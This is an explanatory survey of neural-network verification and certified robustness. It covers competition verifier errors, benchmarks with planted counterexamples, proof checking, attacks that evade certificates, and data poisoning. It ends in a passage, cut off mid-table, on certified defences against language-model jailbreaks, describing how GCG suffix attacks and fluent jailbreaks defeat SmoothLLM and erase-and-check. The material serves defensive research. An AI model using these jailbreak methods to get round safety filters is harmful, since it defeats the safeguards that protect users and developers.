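The organisers list these counts under the heading "Incorrect Results (or Missing CE)", where CE stands for counterexample. With a false proof, a vulnerable network is reported as safe. A failed counterexample is less dangerous, since the network may well be vulnerable anyway. The published totals do not separate false proofs from failed counterexamples, but for several verifiers they limit which of the two could have occurred.

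Agate's errors are probably almost all failed counterexamples. Its developer, David Shriver, describes it as an early implementation and says a last-minute bug in the code that prepares counterexamples made them invalid. The organisers accepted none of Agate's counterexamples in the main track, which fits this explanation.

ACT's three errors in collision avoidance must also be failed counterexamples, because other verifiers proved those properties and nobody refuted the proofs. But SobolBox's two errors are probably false proofs. SobolBox tests a network at many points and reports a proof when the sampled outputs stay well inside the permitted range. Its developer, Sarthak Das, describes these answers as unsound. SobolBox answered all 21 cases in the image-generation benchmark, and both errors were on cases with a valid counterexample, which its sampling could easily have missed.

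NeuralSAT is harder to judge. Two other verifiers settled all 1,080 cases in the sentence-classification benchmark, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. NeuralSAT correctly proved 390 of the 418 provable properties, so at most 28 of its 86 errors were on provable properties and at least 58 were on cases with a real counterexample. In those cases, NeuralSAT could have claimed a false proof or found a counterexample but reported it incorrectly.

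The 2025 and 2026 competition reports list the same version of NeuralSAT's code, so if the listing is accurate, a new bug is unlikely to have caused the errors. The stricter check may have rejected counterexamples that the old tolerance would have accepted, or the new file format for properties may have caused trouble. NeuralSAT's 963 correct answers on this benchmark earned 9,630 points, but its 86 errors there lost it 12,900, which reduced its score on the benchmark to zero. If all 94 of its errors had been timeouts, it would have finished third overall instead of fourth.

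α,β-CROWN answered all 60 cases in the SoundnessBench benchmark, with 14 correct proofs, 45 valid counterexamples and one error, which could be either a false proof or an invalid counterexample. Even if it was a false proof, it would be one compared with 1,982 proofs that nobody refuted. But that ratio isn't an error rate, because it counts every unrefuted proof as correct.

Comparing the number of errors with 2025 would reveal little about whether verifiers are becoming more reliable, because seven verifiers took part that year and 13 in 2026, the main track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24, and the check on counterexamples changed. The guarantees developers claim for a verifier can also change. PyRAT's developers claimed soundness under floating-point rounding in 2025, when it ran without a graphics processor. In 2026 it ran on a machine with one, and they limited the claim to calculations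 on ordinary processors.

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created the second-place verifier, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Vibecheck gave 3,108 correct answers and no counted errors, a better result than most of the established verifiers achieved. However, many of the benchmarks had been public for years, so the developers could test the program on them beforehand. The result is therefore weaker evidence of how Vibecheck would perform on new kinds of cases.

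### Errors that nobody disputes

The vision-transformer benchmark from 2023 was still in use in 2026, and again one verifier, ACT from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 cases. α,β-CROWN was next with 123. No verifier found a counterexample, so the organisers accepted all of ACT's answers and gave it the full score of 100.

There are reasons to doubt this result. ACT was much weaker than α,β-CROWN on other image networks, with 35 proofs against 127 on the CIFAR-100 benchmark, and it proved only one of the 50 provable cases in SAT ReLU. Transformers are usually harder to verify than the networks in either of those benchmarks. The proposers of the transformer benchmark also warned that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT's claims could still be correct if its technique happens to suit these two networks, but the score doesn't confirm them.

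Accepting the claims also affected the other verifiers' scores. The organisers score each verifier relative to the best one, so α,β-CROWN's 123 proofs earned 61.5 points instead of 100. α,β-CROWN still won the competition, and ACT would still have placed tenth without this benchmark.

An answer can also be correct without being a proof. The organisers credited SobolBox with 204 proved properties, including 115 in collision avoidance, although its method cannot prove anything. Other verifiers proved most of these properties, so SobolBox was generally right about them. NNV and n2v include a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. The competition scores an answer by whether it has been refuted, but someone who relies on a single verifier also needs to know how it reached its answer.

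### Planted counterexamples

Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench to test verifiers without relying on a second verifier. Its test cases include some with planted counterexamples, so a verifier that reports a proof for one of these cases has a bug, even if every other verifier timed out.

To plant a counterexample, researchers take an input with a known label and choose a random change within the permitted limit and a random wrong label. They then train the network on two conflicting goals, which are to give that wrong label for the changed input and to resist attacks everywhere else within the limit.

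Ordinary training would keep raising the wrong label's score at the planted point, making the point easier for an attack to find. The training therefore stops rewarding further increases once the wrong label leads by a small margin. For the second goal, Zhou and colleagues used adversarial training, which normally computes a new attack for each image in every round. They found that training the network to resist the newest attack often undid its resistance to earlier ones, and solved this by training on attacks from several recent rounds at once.

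After training, they run a stronger attack and discard every planted counterexample it finds, as well as any point where the network failed to learn the wrong label. Half of the original inputs have no planted counterexample, because otherwise a developer could pass the test by making the verifier never claim a proof. The collection has 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. It includes fully connected networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers, and three types of unit.

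With this collection, Zhou and colleagues found bugs in three well-known verifiers: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou. The group includes developers of α,β-CROWN, so some of the bugs they reported were in their own program. A false proof on a planted case shows that a bug exists but not where it is. A tool called DelBugV can help locate the bug by shrinking the network to a smaller one that still triggers it.

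The 2026 competition used a version of the benchmark with 60 cases and two networks. SuperSimple's projected gradient descent found none of the planted points, while PyRAT found 7, NeuralSAT 13, Vibecheck 39 and α,β-CROWN 45. The points are therefore hard to find with a standard attack, but the best verifiers can find many of them.

A verifier that runs out of time on a planted case neither passes nor fails. PyRAT gave no answer in 39 of the 60 cases and CORA in 46, so their lack of errors is only weak evidence that they are sound. Fast verifiers face a harder test because they answer more often.

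### Logic formulas with known answers

SAT ReLU, proposed by Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester, gets its known answers from logical formulas instead of training. Each case starts from a random formula with 2 to 100 true-or-false variables. The formula is a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c", and is satisfiable if some choice of values makes every clause true. Manino generated 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas and turned each into a network that has a counterexample exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

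One encoding represents true as 1 and false as 0. The clause "a or not b or c" fails only when a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0. A ReLU unit that computes b − a − c outputs 1 in that case and 0 for every other combination of 0s and 1s. The network has one such unit per clause, and its first output is 1 minus their sum, so it reaches 1 only if no clause fails.

However, the verifier may assign each variable any value between 0 and 1. If it sets them all to 0.5, the unit for every clause of three different variables receives −0.5 and outputs zero, so even an unsatisfiable formula would appear to have a solution. A second output prevents this by summing ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) over all variables. Each term is zero when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between. A counterexample must make the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. This encoding uses one hidden unit per clause and two per variable,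 the same number as in Manino's networks.

α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 cases correctly. SuperSimple made 14 errors, all on satisfiable formulas. Some or all of these may be counterexamples that failed the check, because a gradient attack can easily stop at 0.001 instead of exactly 0, which would be enough to fail under the encoding above.

NeuralSAT had a perfect result here but 94 errors elsewhere, which shows how little a single test of this kind covers. The SAT ReLU networks have one hidden layer and no convolutions or attention, so verifying them doesn't use much of a verifier's code.

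The competition doesn't yet use the known answers from either benchmark to decide which verifiers are right. Ladner and colleagues say the organisers will explore doing so. For now, the competition penalises a verifier for a false proof of a planted case only if a rival finds a valid counterexample.

### Comparing bounds with sample runs

Another test checks the verifier's intermediate calculations instead of its final answer. Developers run the network on sample inputs from the region and check that the resulting values lie within the limits the verifier computed. ACT's developers say it includes such a check.

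Such a check can find a bug even when no certificate is false. Suppose again that a faulty verifier ignores v in the score 1 + 3u − 4v, and that u and v equal the changes in two separate inputs. For changes of up to 0.1, the verifier computes a lowest score of 0.7 and certifies the answer. The certificate is true because the true radius is 1/7, so a search for counterexamples would find none. But running the network with u = −0.1 and v = 0.1 gives a score of 0.3, which is below the verifier's minimum of 0.7.

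The check can still miss a bug if the computed limits are loose. In a network where u and v are always equal, the score never falls below 0.9 for the same changes, so no sample falls below the faulty limit of 0.7. Samples may also miss the extreme values in a network with thousands of inputs, because the worst combination of inputs is one of an enormous number.

### Proofs that a second program can check

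These tests can reveal bugs in a verifier, but they can't show that a particular "proved" result is correct. A proof-producing verifier outputs a proof with its answer, and a much smaller program, the checker, examines that proof. The user then has to trust only the checker for that step. Isac and colleagues published a neural network verifier of this kind in 2022.

For ReLU networks, a proof can consist of a list of cases and a short calculation for each. Suppose a network with one input t has the score 1 − ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t), and the claim is that this stays positive for t between −0.6 and 0.6. Interval arithmetic gives each unit a range from 0 to 0.6 and therefore a lowest score of −0.2, so the verifier has to split the problem:

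1. If t is at least 0, the score is 1 − t. A counterexample would need 1 − t ≤ 0. Adding the limit t ≤ 0.6 gives 1 ≤ 0.6, which is impossible.
2. If t is below 0, the score is 1 + t. A counterexample would need 1 + t ≤ 0. Adding the limit −t ≤ 0.6 again gives 1 ≤ 0.6.

For larger networks, the verifier has to multiply the inequalities by suitable numbers before adding them. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever the linear inequalities have no solution. Checking the multipliers takes only multiplication and addition, although finding them may be difficult. The checker also confirms that the cases cover every possibility. If a bug made the verifier skip negative values of t, the second case would be missing and the checker would reject the proof.

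The checker does not have to rely on the verifier's arithmetic. If rounding changed the second multiplier in the first case to 0.999, the sum would be 1 − 0.001t ≤ 0.5994. This is still impossible for t up to 0.6, and a checker that uses exact fractions can confirm it.

The extra work of producing a proof depends mainly on how many cases the verifier creates by splitting units, because it has to record multipliers for each one. Proofs are therefore longest for the hardest problems, where a second verifier is also least likely to confirm the result. The verifier also has to keep information it would otherwise discard. Zhou and colleagues add that proof production works only for the verifier it was built into, so it can't be used to test most others. Duong and Nguyen, who develop NeuralSAT, have since published work with Dwyer on generating and checking such proofs.

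A verifier can produce a valid proof of the wrong claim if it misreads its input files. Before any calculation starts, a program has to read the network and the property from these files and turn them into inequalities. If it misread the limit of 0.6 as 0.06, the verifier could produce a valid proof for a region a tenth as wide. The risk is realistic because the competition's original file format for properties had no precise definition. Each verifier had its own program for reading the format, and these programs differed slightly in what they accepted. The new version introduced in 2026 has a formal grammar and shared programs for reading it. A checker that reads the original files itself would catch a mistake by the verifier, but it could also misread them.

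A program that checks a verifier's proofs may also contain bugs, though it is smaller than the verifier and easier to examine. Tobler and colleagues proved their Dafny certifier itself correct, so its answers don't each need a separate proof. Neither approach covers rounding in the deployed network unless the proof includes it.

VNN-COMP still accepts a verifier's "proved" result without supporting evidence. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal. Such a rule would have required ACT to supply a checkable proof for each of its 200 transformer cases.

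## Attacks outside the certified region

An attacker can succeed with a change larger than the certified radius even when the certificate's theorem, program and arithmetic are all correct. In 2020, researchers showed that such changes can be hard to see and that the altered image can receive its own certificate, sometimes with a larger radius than the original's. Other researchers have used certified radii to find smaller adversarial changes. These attacks don't make any certificate false, unlike the rounding attacks, which find counterexamples inside the radius. But they make a certificate on an incoming image weaker evidence that its label is correct.

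### The Shadow Attack

*Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) presents the Shadow Attack, designed to produce natural-looking images that receive both a wrong label and a certificate with a large radius. The attack can't hide its changes by limiting their norm, as projected gradient descent usually does, because the certificates rule out small changes. If two images have different labels and certified radii of r and r′, their certified regions cannot overlap, since an image in both would need two labels. An attacker who wants a radius of r′ must therefore change the original by at least r + r′.

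Instead of limiting the norm, the Shadow Attack penalises features that make a change noticeable. For a change δ and a chosen wrong label, it minimises

error + λ₁C(δ) + λ₂T(δ) + λ₃D(δ).

The error is low when the network confidently gives the wrong label. The weights λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ set the strength of the penalties:

- C(δ) grows with the average size of the change in each colour channel, so it discourages large shifts in brightness or colour.
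- T(δ), the total variation, grows when neighbouring pixels change by different amounts, so it favours smooth changes.
- D(δ) grows when the red, green and blue values of a pixel change by different amounts, so it favours making pixels lighter or darker over changing their hue.

If an attacker brightens every colour value by 8 levels, the change has zero total variation and the result looks like a slightly longer exposure. A checkerboard pattern that raises and lowers alternate pixels by 8 levels has the same l2 length, but it looks like grain because the changes to neighbouring pixels differ by 16 levels. On a standard ImageNet input of 150,528 numbers, both changes have an l2 length of about 12.2, more than ten times the average certified radius in any of Ghiasi and colleagues' smoothing experiments.

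To get a certificate from randomized smoothing, the attack has to mislead the network on most noisy copies of the altered image, so it averages the error over 400 copies. Once the network gives the copies the same wrong label, the standard formula gives a large radius. The certificate is true because the nearby images get the wrong label too.

Ghiasi and colleagues report that the attack succeeded on every image for which the smoothed classifier returned a prediction. A stricter version, which changes all three colour channels by the same amount, succeeded on 98.5%. In their main example, an ImageNet image had a certified radius of 0.13, and the altered, mislabelled version had a certified radius of 0.24. If both certificates are true, the two images are at least 0.37 apart.

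The table shows the average radii in their experiments.

| Images | Noise σ | Unaltered images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

The paper describes the attacked images' radii as larger on average, but this isn't true for ImageNet at the two higher noise levels. One reason may be that the attack tried every wrong label on CIFAR-10 but, to save computation, only ten of the 999 on ImageNet.

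The attack also worked on CIFAR-10 networks certified with interval bounds. At an l-infinity limit of 8/255, eight large networks correctly classified and certified an average of 28.83% of unaltered images, and misclassified and certified 32.68% of attacked ones. At 2/255, the figures were 46.10% and 50.23%, although the paper's text gives a success rate of only about 15% for that limit. The rates for attacked images don't separate out images that the networks misclassified before the attack, so the attack may not have caused all of the errors.

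### Smaller changes with GhostCert

Vo, Haq and colleagues (2025), in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, showed that the changes can be much smaller. Their attack, GhostCert, divides an image along the outlines of objects and alters only the five regions that most influence the network's answer. It uses projected gradient descent to search for a change within those regions, up to a chosen l2 length.

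In one example, the original image had a certified radius of 0.40. The Shadow Attack made a change of length 13.28 and obtained a radius of 1.14 for the wrong label. GhostCert obtained a radius of 1.23 with a change of length 4. That radius is the largest that 1,000 votes can certify with σ = 0.5. Regions certified for different labels cannot overlap, so GhostCert's image had to be at least 0.40 + 1.23 = 1.63 from the original. Its change was about two and a half times that minimum.

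Vo and colleagues tested attacks on 100 correctly classified ImageNet images for each combination of network and noise level. Against a smoothed ensemble of three networks with σ = 0.25, GhostCert succeeded on nearly 100% of images, compared with about 40% for the Shadow Attack. However, their formal definition of success for these attacks includes any image that loses the certificate for its original label, even if the classifier abstains. In a stricter test, an attack succeeded only if the image was certified for a wrong label chosen beforehand. GhostCert still succeeded on more than 80% of images, and the best version of the Shadow Attack on just over 20%. Success rates in this test were lower with more noise.

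Vo and colleagues also asked people which attack's images looked more natural. Between 58% and 74% chose GhostCert's, depending on the length of the change. Both images in each pair were altered, so the study does not show how many people would have noticed an alteration without the comparison.

### Using certified radii to guide an attack

An attacker can also use certificates to search for the smallest successful change. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that does this in two stages. Before it finds an adversarial example, the attack uses the certified radius to avoid steps that are too short to change the answer. After it finds one, it uses the certificate for the wrong answer to move back towards the original input.

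The linear classifier with score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 6 illustrates both stages. At (1, 1) the answer is "yes" with a radius of 0.2, so the attacker knows that no shorter step can change it. A step of 0.3 in the direction that lowers the score fastest brings the score to −0.5, which gives "no" with a radius of 0.1. The attacker can then move back by 0.099 without testing the new point, because the certificate guarantees that the answer there is still "no". The remaining change has a length of 0.201, almost the smallest possible.

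For deep networks, the attack repeats these steps and combines the certified regions of all the points it has visited. The table compares it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which found the second-smallest changes. All the networks use randomized smoothing. The last two columns show how much the median change exceeded the original image's certified radius.

| Images | Noise σ | Success, guided (%) | Success, PGD (%) | Median l2 change, guided | Median l2 change, PGD | Excess over radius, guided (%) | Excess over radius, PGD (%) |
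|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | 90 | 91 | 2.02 | 2.17 | 82 | 96 |
| MNIST | 1.0 | 97 | 99 | 2.23 | 2.62 | 90 | 123 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 91 | 92 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 56 | 72 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 96 | 99 | 1.26 | 1.46 | 56 | 77 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 63 | 82 | 1.14 | 2.05 | 127 | 211 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 52 | 91 | 1.43 | 3.42 | 157 | 188 |

Cullen and colleagues report that their guided attack's median change was on average 11% smaller than the next best attack's on MNIST, 12% smaller on CIFAR-10 and 52% smaller on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure probably overstates the advantage. The medians include only successful attacks, and the guided attack failed on many more ImageNet images than PGD did, perhaps the ones that required larger changes. Limited computing time also meant that Cullen and colleagues tuned PGD on only 50 ImageNet images, compared with 500 for their own attack. On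 MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the success rates are similar, knowing the certificates helps the attacker only modestly.

On CIFAR-10, the median successful change was only 56% longer than the radius certified by smoothing. For about half of the images that the attack broke, the true radius is therefore at most 1.56 times the certified one.

Cullen and colleagues recommend keeping certificates confidential. Withholding only the radius would achieve little, because anyone who knows σ and the vote shares can calculate it. In some of their experiments, the attack still found smaller changes than other attacks did when the attacker's estimate of σ was 50% too high. They therefore suggest releasing only the predicted label. This could slow an attacker who can only query an online service, but one with a copy of the network can compute the certificates directly. Releasing only the label would also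 deprive honest users of the information certification was meant to provide.

### Certificates for images of unknown origin

In a 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues generalize from attacks like these, arguing that a certificate can't help tell clean inputs from attacked ones, because adversarial examples can have certificates too. They also argue that the radius doesn't measure the effort an attack would take, because an attacker can use the certificates as a guide.

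Their argument is correct for an attacker who deliberately aims for a large radius. It is too strong as a claim about every attack, since the Shadow Attack's images had different radii from unaltered ones on average. But the difference would be hard to use to detect attacks. A rule that rejected images with small radii would have tended to favour the attacked images on CIFAR-10 and to reject them on ImageNet with σ of 0.5 or 1.

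The claim about effort is less convincing. If a certified radius is correct, an attacker must still change the input by at least that distance, even when using the certificates as a guide. *Et Tu Certifications*, by Cullen and colleagues, itself describes the size of the certified region as a reliable proxy for the attacker's effort and the chance of detection. The Shadow Attack is better evidence against that view, because it shows that a large change to the input can be hard to detect.

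Researchers who develop certificates can reply that their theorems never covered changes outside the radius. The Shadow Attack and GhostCert papers agree, and both state that the certificates remain true. Some certification papers also spell out their assumptions. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* assumes that the attacker knows the network and the original input but not the random seed, does not control the computation, and has to keep the altered input very close to the original.

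This reply fully answers any suggestion that the attacks disprove the theorems. It also defends certified accuracy, which the Shadow Attack doesn't affect because researchers measure it on unaltered images with known labels.

The reply is less satisfactory for a deployed system, which computes a certificate around whatever image it receives. That certificate covers the original image only if nobody changed it by more than the certified radius, and the user needs a separate reason to believe this. A known limit on a sensor's measurement error could be one, but a picture uploaded by a stranger has no comparable limit. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* justifies its limit by saying that the attacker wants the change to be imperceptible. That reasoning fails against the Shadow Attack, because a change can be hard to see without being small in norm.

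The reply also does not justify describing certificates as stronger than the theorem proves. Even Ghiasi and colleagues, whose abstract correctly limits certificates to norm-bounded changes, then describe them as "a rigorous guarantee that the input is not adversarially manipulated". Readers who are not specialists may well take this shorthand literally. *Et Tu Certifications* warns that non-experts could gain a false sense of security, but its experiments test attacks, not how people understand certificates, so the extent of the misunderstanding remains unknown.

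A large certified radius may also be a poor guide to choosing a practical defence. *Randomized Smoothing under Attack* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2022) tested smoothing against attackers who could see only the classifier's outputs. The settings that gave high certified robustness differed greatly from those that stopped these attacks while keeping the classifier accurate.

### Other norms and other data

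A certificate for one norm can be almost useless against attacks measured in another. On a standard ImageNet input, an l2 radius of 0.5 covers a uniform change of at most a third of an 8-bit level in every color value. Brightening the whole image by one level is a change of l2 length about 1.52. Covering every l-infinity change of up to 8/255 would take an l2 radius of about 12.2, but randomized smoothing with σ = 1 and 100,000 votes cannot certify a radius above 3.81.

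More noise or more votes would raise that limit, but the problem gets worse as images get larger. *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) cites proofs that, for l_p norms with p above 2, the largest radius smoothing can certify shrinks in proportion to d^(1/p − 1/2), where d is the number of values in the input, or 1/√d for l-infinity. A standard ImageNet input has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so its l-infinity limit is about one-seventh as large. The proofs apply to methods that use only the frequencies of the labels under noise.

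When the kind of data changes, a system can still compute a valid certificate for each new image, but its certified accuracy on the old test set may no longer apply. For example, a network tested on daytime photographs may be correct and certifiable on a far smaller share of photographs taken at night.

Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, give a bound for such cases:

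average loss on new data ≤ average loss on old data + ρL.

If the relationship between inputs and correct labels stays the same, the average loss on the new data is at most the average loss on the old data plus L times ρ. The loss measures error from 0 to 1, and L is an upper bound on how fast it can change as the input moves. The shift ρ is the smallest average distance the old inputs would have to move to match the new ones. If the average loss on the old data is 0.1 and L is 2, a shift of 0.2 gives a bound of 0.5. A shift of 0.45 gives a bound of 1, which guarantees nothing because 1 is the maximum loss. A certificate for a single image does not establish the value of ρ or show that the relationship between inputs and labels has stayed the same.

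### Poisoned training data

Robustness certificates describe a finished network, so they do not protect against an attacker who alters its training data. In *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (2020), Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues altered training images to shrink the certified radii of one chosen class. They left the labels unchanged and, on CIFAR-10, altered each colour value by less than 8 levels. Their program repeatedly trains a network on the altered images and adjusts the images to reduce the chosen class's average radius.

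The table shows the effect on CIFAR-10 ship images at σ = 0.25 for three training methods: adding Gaussian noise to the training images, maximising the certified radius directly (MACER) and using adversarial examples (SmoothAdv). An image counts as certified if the network classifies it correctly with a radius above zero.

| Training method | Average radius, clean data | Average radius, poisoned data | Certified, clean data (%) | Certified, poisoned data (%) |
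|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.521 | 0.059 | 85.76 | 26.84 |
| MACER | 0.593 | 0.379 | 83.84 | 72.41 |
| SmoothAdv | 0.504 | 0.271 | 78.76 | 55.78 |

The poisoning made the network less robust, and the certificates correctly reflected this. With Gaussian-noise training, the average l2 change that a PGD attack needed to fool the smoothed classifier fell from 1.754 to 0.132. A developer who tested the network on clean images of ships would notice the small radii. The average radius over all ten classes could hide much of the damage, because the drop for ships would lower that average by only about 0.05 if the other classes were unaffected.

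Ordinary poisoning attacks don't necessarily have this effect. One that Mehra and colleagues designed against standard training reduced accuracy on the target class from 92.71% to 0.36%. The same altered images hardly affected a network trained with Gaussian noise, whose accuracy fell from 88.84% to 88.38%. The attacker therefore had to design the images against certified training, although images designed against one certified training method also weakened networks trained with the others.

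Other certificates cover poisoned training data, but they also have limits. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) points out that BagFlip, an earlier method, cannot certify multiclass models with binary input features against attackers who also change labels. The new framework covers this case if the attacker changes no more than a stated number of features.

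### Forced abstentions and oversized patches

An attacker may try to make a system refuse an input rather than mislabel it. Someone then has to examine the input by hand or do without an answer. Suppose the system answers only if it can certify a radius of at least 0.1. At (1, 1), the linear classifier has an l2 radius of 0.2, so the system accepts the input. Moving the input by 0.11 towards the decision boundary reduces the radius to 0.09, so the system refuses it, although the label has not changed. The original certificate guarantees the label for changes of up to 0.2 but guarantees an answer only for changes of up to 0.1.

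Vo and colleagues recorded how often the classifier abstained when they tried to obtain a certificate for a chosen wrong label. Against a single smoothed ImageNet network with σ = 0.5, GhostCert changes of length 2 caused abstentions on 84% of the images, and changes of length 10 did so on 45%. With σ = 0.25 or σ = 1, changes of length 2 caused abstentions on only 8%. These attacks were not designed to cause abstentions, so the figures don't show how often a dedicated attack would succeed.

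Defences against adversarial patches assume a limit on the patch's size rather than a norm bound. A patch is a small area of the image that the attacker may change completely, like a sticker on a sign. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) describes HiCert, which covers different parts of an image with masks and checks the network's label and confidence for each masked copy. The proof assumes that at least one mask covers the whole patch, so the patch cannot affect the result for that copy.

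The positions of the masks determine the largest patch that a mask-based certificate can cover. Suppose square masks are 50 pixels wide and begin every 19 pixels across and down a 224-pixel image. A patch up to 50 − 19 + 1 = 32 pixels wide always fits inside at least one mask, provided the masks reach the edges of the image. A patch 33 pixels wide covers only slightly more of the image (2.17% instead of 2.04%), but it can be placed so that part of it shows in every masked copy. It may still fail to fool the network, but the certificate no longer guarantees that it will fail.

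## Certificates for language models and their assumptions

Most published guarantees for language models concern jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. Several of these guarantees depend on how the attack behaves as well as how much of the prompt the attacker changes. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, argue that jailbreaks written in ordinary language do not behave as two of the best-known guarantees require. A newer theorem fails because its proof holds only under a much stricter condition than the one the theorem states.

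### What changes with text

Certificates for text usually count edits, because text cannot change by tiny amounts as pixel values can. Each edit replaces, adds or removes a whole character or token (a word or word fragment that the model reads). The number of edits is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Changing one letter turns "you may now enter" into "you may not enter", while completely rewording a request can leave its meaning the same. For images, a limit such as 8/255 is small enough that the true label should not change, but there is no equivalent limit on the number of edits for text.

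The output is also harder to check than an image label, which a program can compare directly with another. Researchers usually leave the decision about whether a text is harmful to a judge, which may be another language model or a search for stock refusal phrases. A guarantee that jailbreaks will fail then applies only to the judge's verdicts, so a harmful answer that the judge misses counts as a success for the defence.

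### SmoothLLM and its vote

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, adapted the idea of smoothing to jailbreaks. Their main target was GCG, an attack that uses gradients to search for a string of characters, often nonsensical, to append to a harmful request. They found that changing a few characters often disables such a suffix. Their defence works in three steps:

1. The program makes N copies of the prompt and randomly changes a fixed share of the characters in each.
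2. The model answers every copy, and a judge marks each answer as a jailbreak or not.
3. The program returns an answer that agrees with the majority.

The defence succeeds when at least half the copies defeat the attack. With 11 copies, that means at least six. If each copy independently defeats the attack with probability α, the defence has a 98.8% chance of success when α is 0.8, but only 24.7% when α is 0.4. The vote amplifies whichever outcome is more likely on a single copy, so extra copies help only if α is above one half.

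Image smoothing measures the vote share on the actual input. SmoothLLM's guarantee instead derives the corresponding quantity, α, from the assumption that the attack suffix is k-unstable, meaning that the jailbreak always fails once at least k of the suffix's characters have changed.

For example, suppose a prompt has 240 characters, the last 100 are the suffix, and the program changes 24 characters in each copy. On average, ten of the changes fall in the suffix. If k is 6, at least k changes fall in the suffix in 97.8% of copies, and the vote almost never fails. If k is 10, the share drops to 58.2%, and a vote over 11 copies has about a 71% chance of stopping the attack. If k is 15, the share is only 2.5% and the guarantee is useless. A user can't determine k from the prompt, so they have to estimate it from known attacks and hope that new ones are as fragile.

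### A probabilistic version of the assumption

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested whether attacks really stop working after a certain number of changes. They used 500 harmful requests, two models with seven billion parameters each (Llama 2 and Vicuna), and two attacks: GCG and PAIR, in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt. The success rate fell quickly with the first few changes and then levelled off above zero. For GCG on Llama 2, their fitted curves are

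success rate after k scattered changes ≈ 0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

success rate after k changes in one block ≈ 0.165e^(−0.112k) + 0.043.

After ten changes, about 2% of attacks still succeed in the first case and nearly 10% in the second. Because of the constants at the end, no value of k satisfies the strict assumption on these curves. PAIR's success rate fell more slowly and generally levelled off higher, because its prompts depend less on exact characters.

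If some attacks still succeed after k or more changes, the strict assumption that none do overstates the guarantee. That makes it too optimistic, rather than "overly conservative" as Kumarappan and Mehrotra call it. They instead allow a jailbreak to succeed with probability at most ε after k or more changes, which lowers the bound on α by multiplying it by 1 − ε.

In the paper's worked example, an organisation wants a 95% chance of stopping GCG attacks on Llama 2 and accepts ε = 0.05. The first curve falls below 5% at k = 6. With the same prompt lengths as above, α is at least 0.95 × 0.978, or about 0.93. The paper recommends ten copies, but by its formula two would already give a 99.5% chance of stopping the attack, since a tie counts as a successful defence.

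That figure shows how much the calculation depends on treating each copy as an independent trial. The definition requires the probability ε to hold for each individual suffix, but the curves show averages over many attacks, which cannot certify a single prompt. Suppose 5% of suffixes survive every change and the other 95% never survive six changes. The average is still 5%, but no number of copies would stop the durable suffixes, so the defence would fail on 5% of attacks. The formula for ten copies predicts about 0.002%.

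The proof also counts every selected character as changed, although a random replacement sometimes repeats the original. Robey and colleagues' formula corrected for this, and omitting the correction makes the bound slightly too high. More seriously, the measured attacks were not designed to defeat SmoothLLM. An attacker who searched for suffixes that survive random changes could raise ε above the value the organisation had measured. Kumarappan and Mehrotra say users would have to refit the curves for each model and attack.

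### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) presents a defence with a simpler proof. Erase-and-check runs a safety filter on the whole prompt, then on versions with the last token erased, the last two erased, and so on up to a limit of d tokens. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version. If an attacker appends at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of the versions checked is the original request. Erase-and-check therefore blocks the attack whenever the filter flags that request on its own.

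The proof doesn't rely on voting or on any assumption about how fragile the suffix is. But the guarantee doesn't cover harmful requests that the filter misses when the attacker adds nothing to them. Pratap and colleagues cite certified accuracies of 92% and 99% for the paper's two filters, so the weaker one leaves 8% of harmful requests without a guarantee.

The method also produces more false alarms than the filter alone. With d = 20, a harmless prompt has to pass 21 checks. If each check independently had a 1% chance of a false alarm, erase-and-check would block 19% of harmless prompts. The real figure would usually be lower because the checks overlap, but *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* reports that accuracy on safe prompts falls as d grows, especially with Llama 2 as the filter.

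The paper lists running time as the main limitation. Covering a block of up to 20 added tokens anywhere in a 100-token prompt takes about 1,800 checks. If the added tokens can be scattered, covering just three takes more than 166,000 checks.

### An audit with fluent prompts

Pratap and colleagues tested both defences against fluent jailbreaks that rely on their meaning and have no separate suffix to damage or erase. They collected 100 prompts from more than 40 public sources and ran them on six models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. SmoothLLM used ten copies of each prompt, with 10% of the characters changed in each copy. Erase-and-check erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of each prompt. The table shows the percentage of jailbreaks that succeeded.

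| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 0 | 4 |
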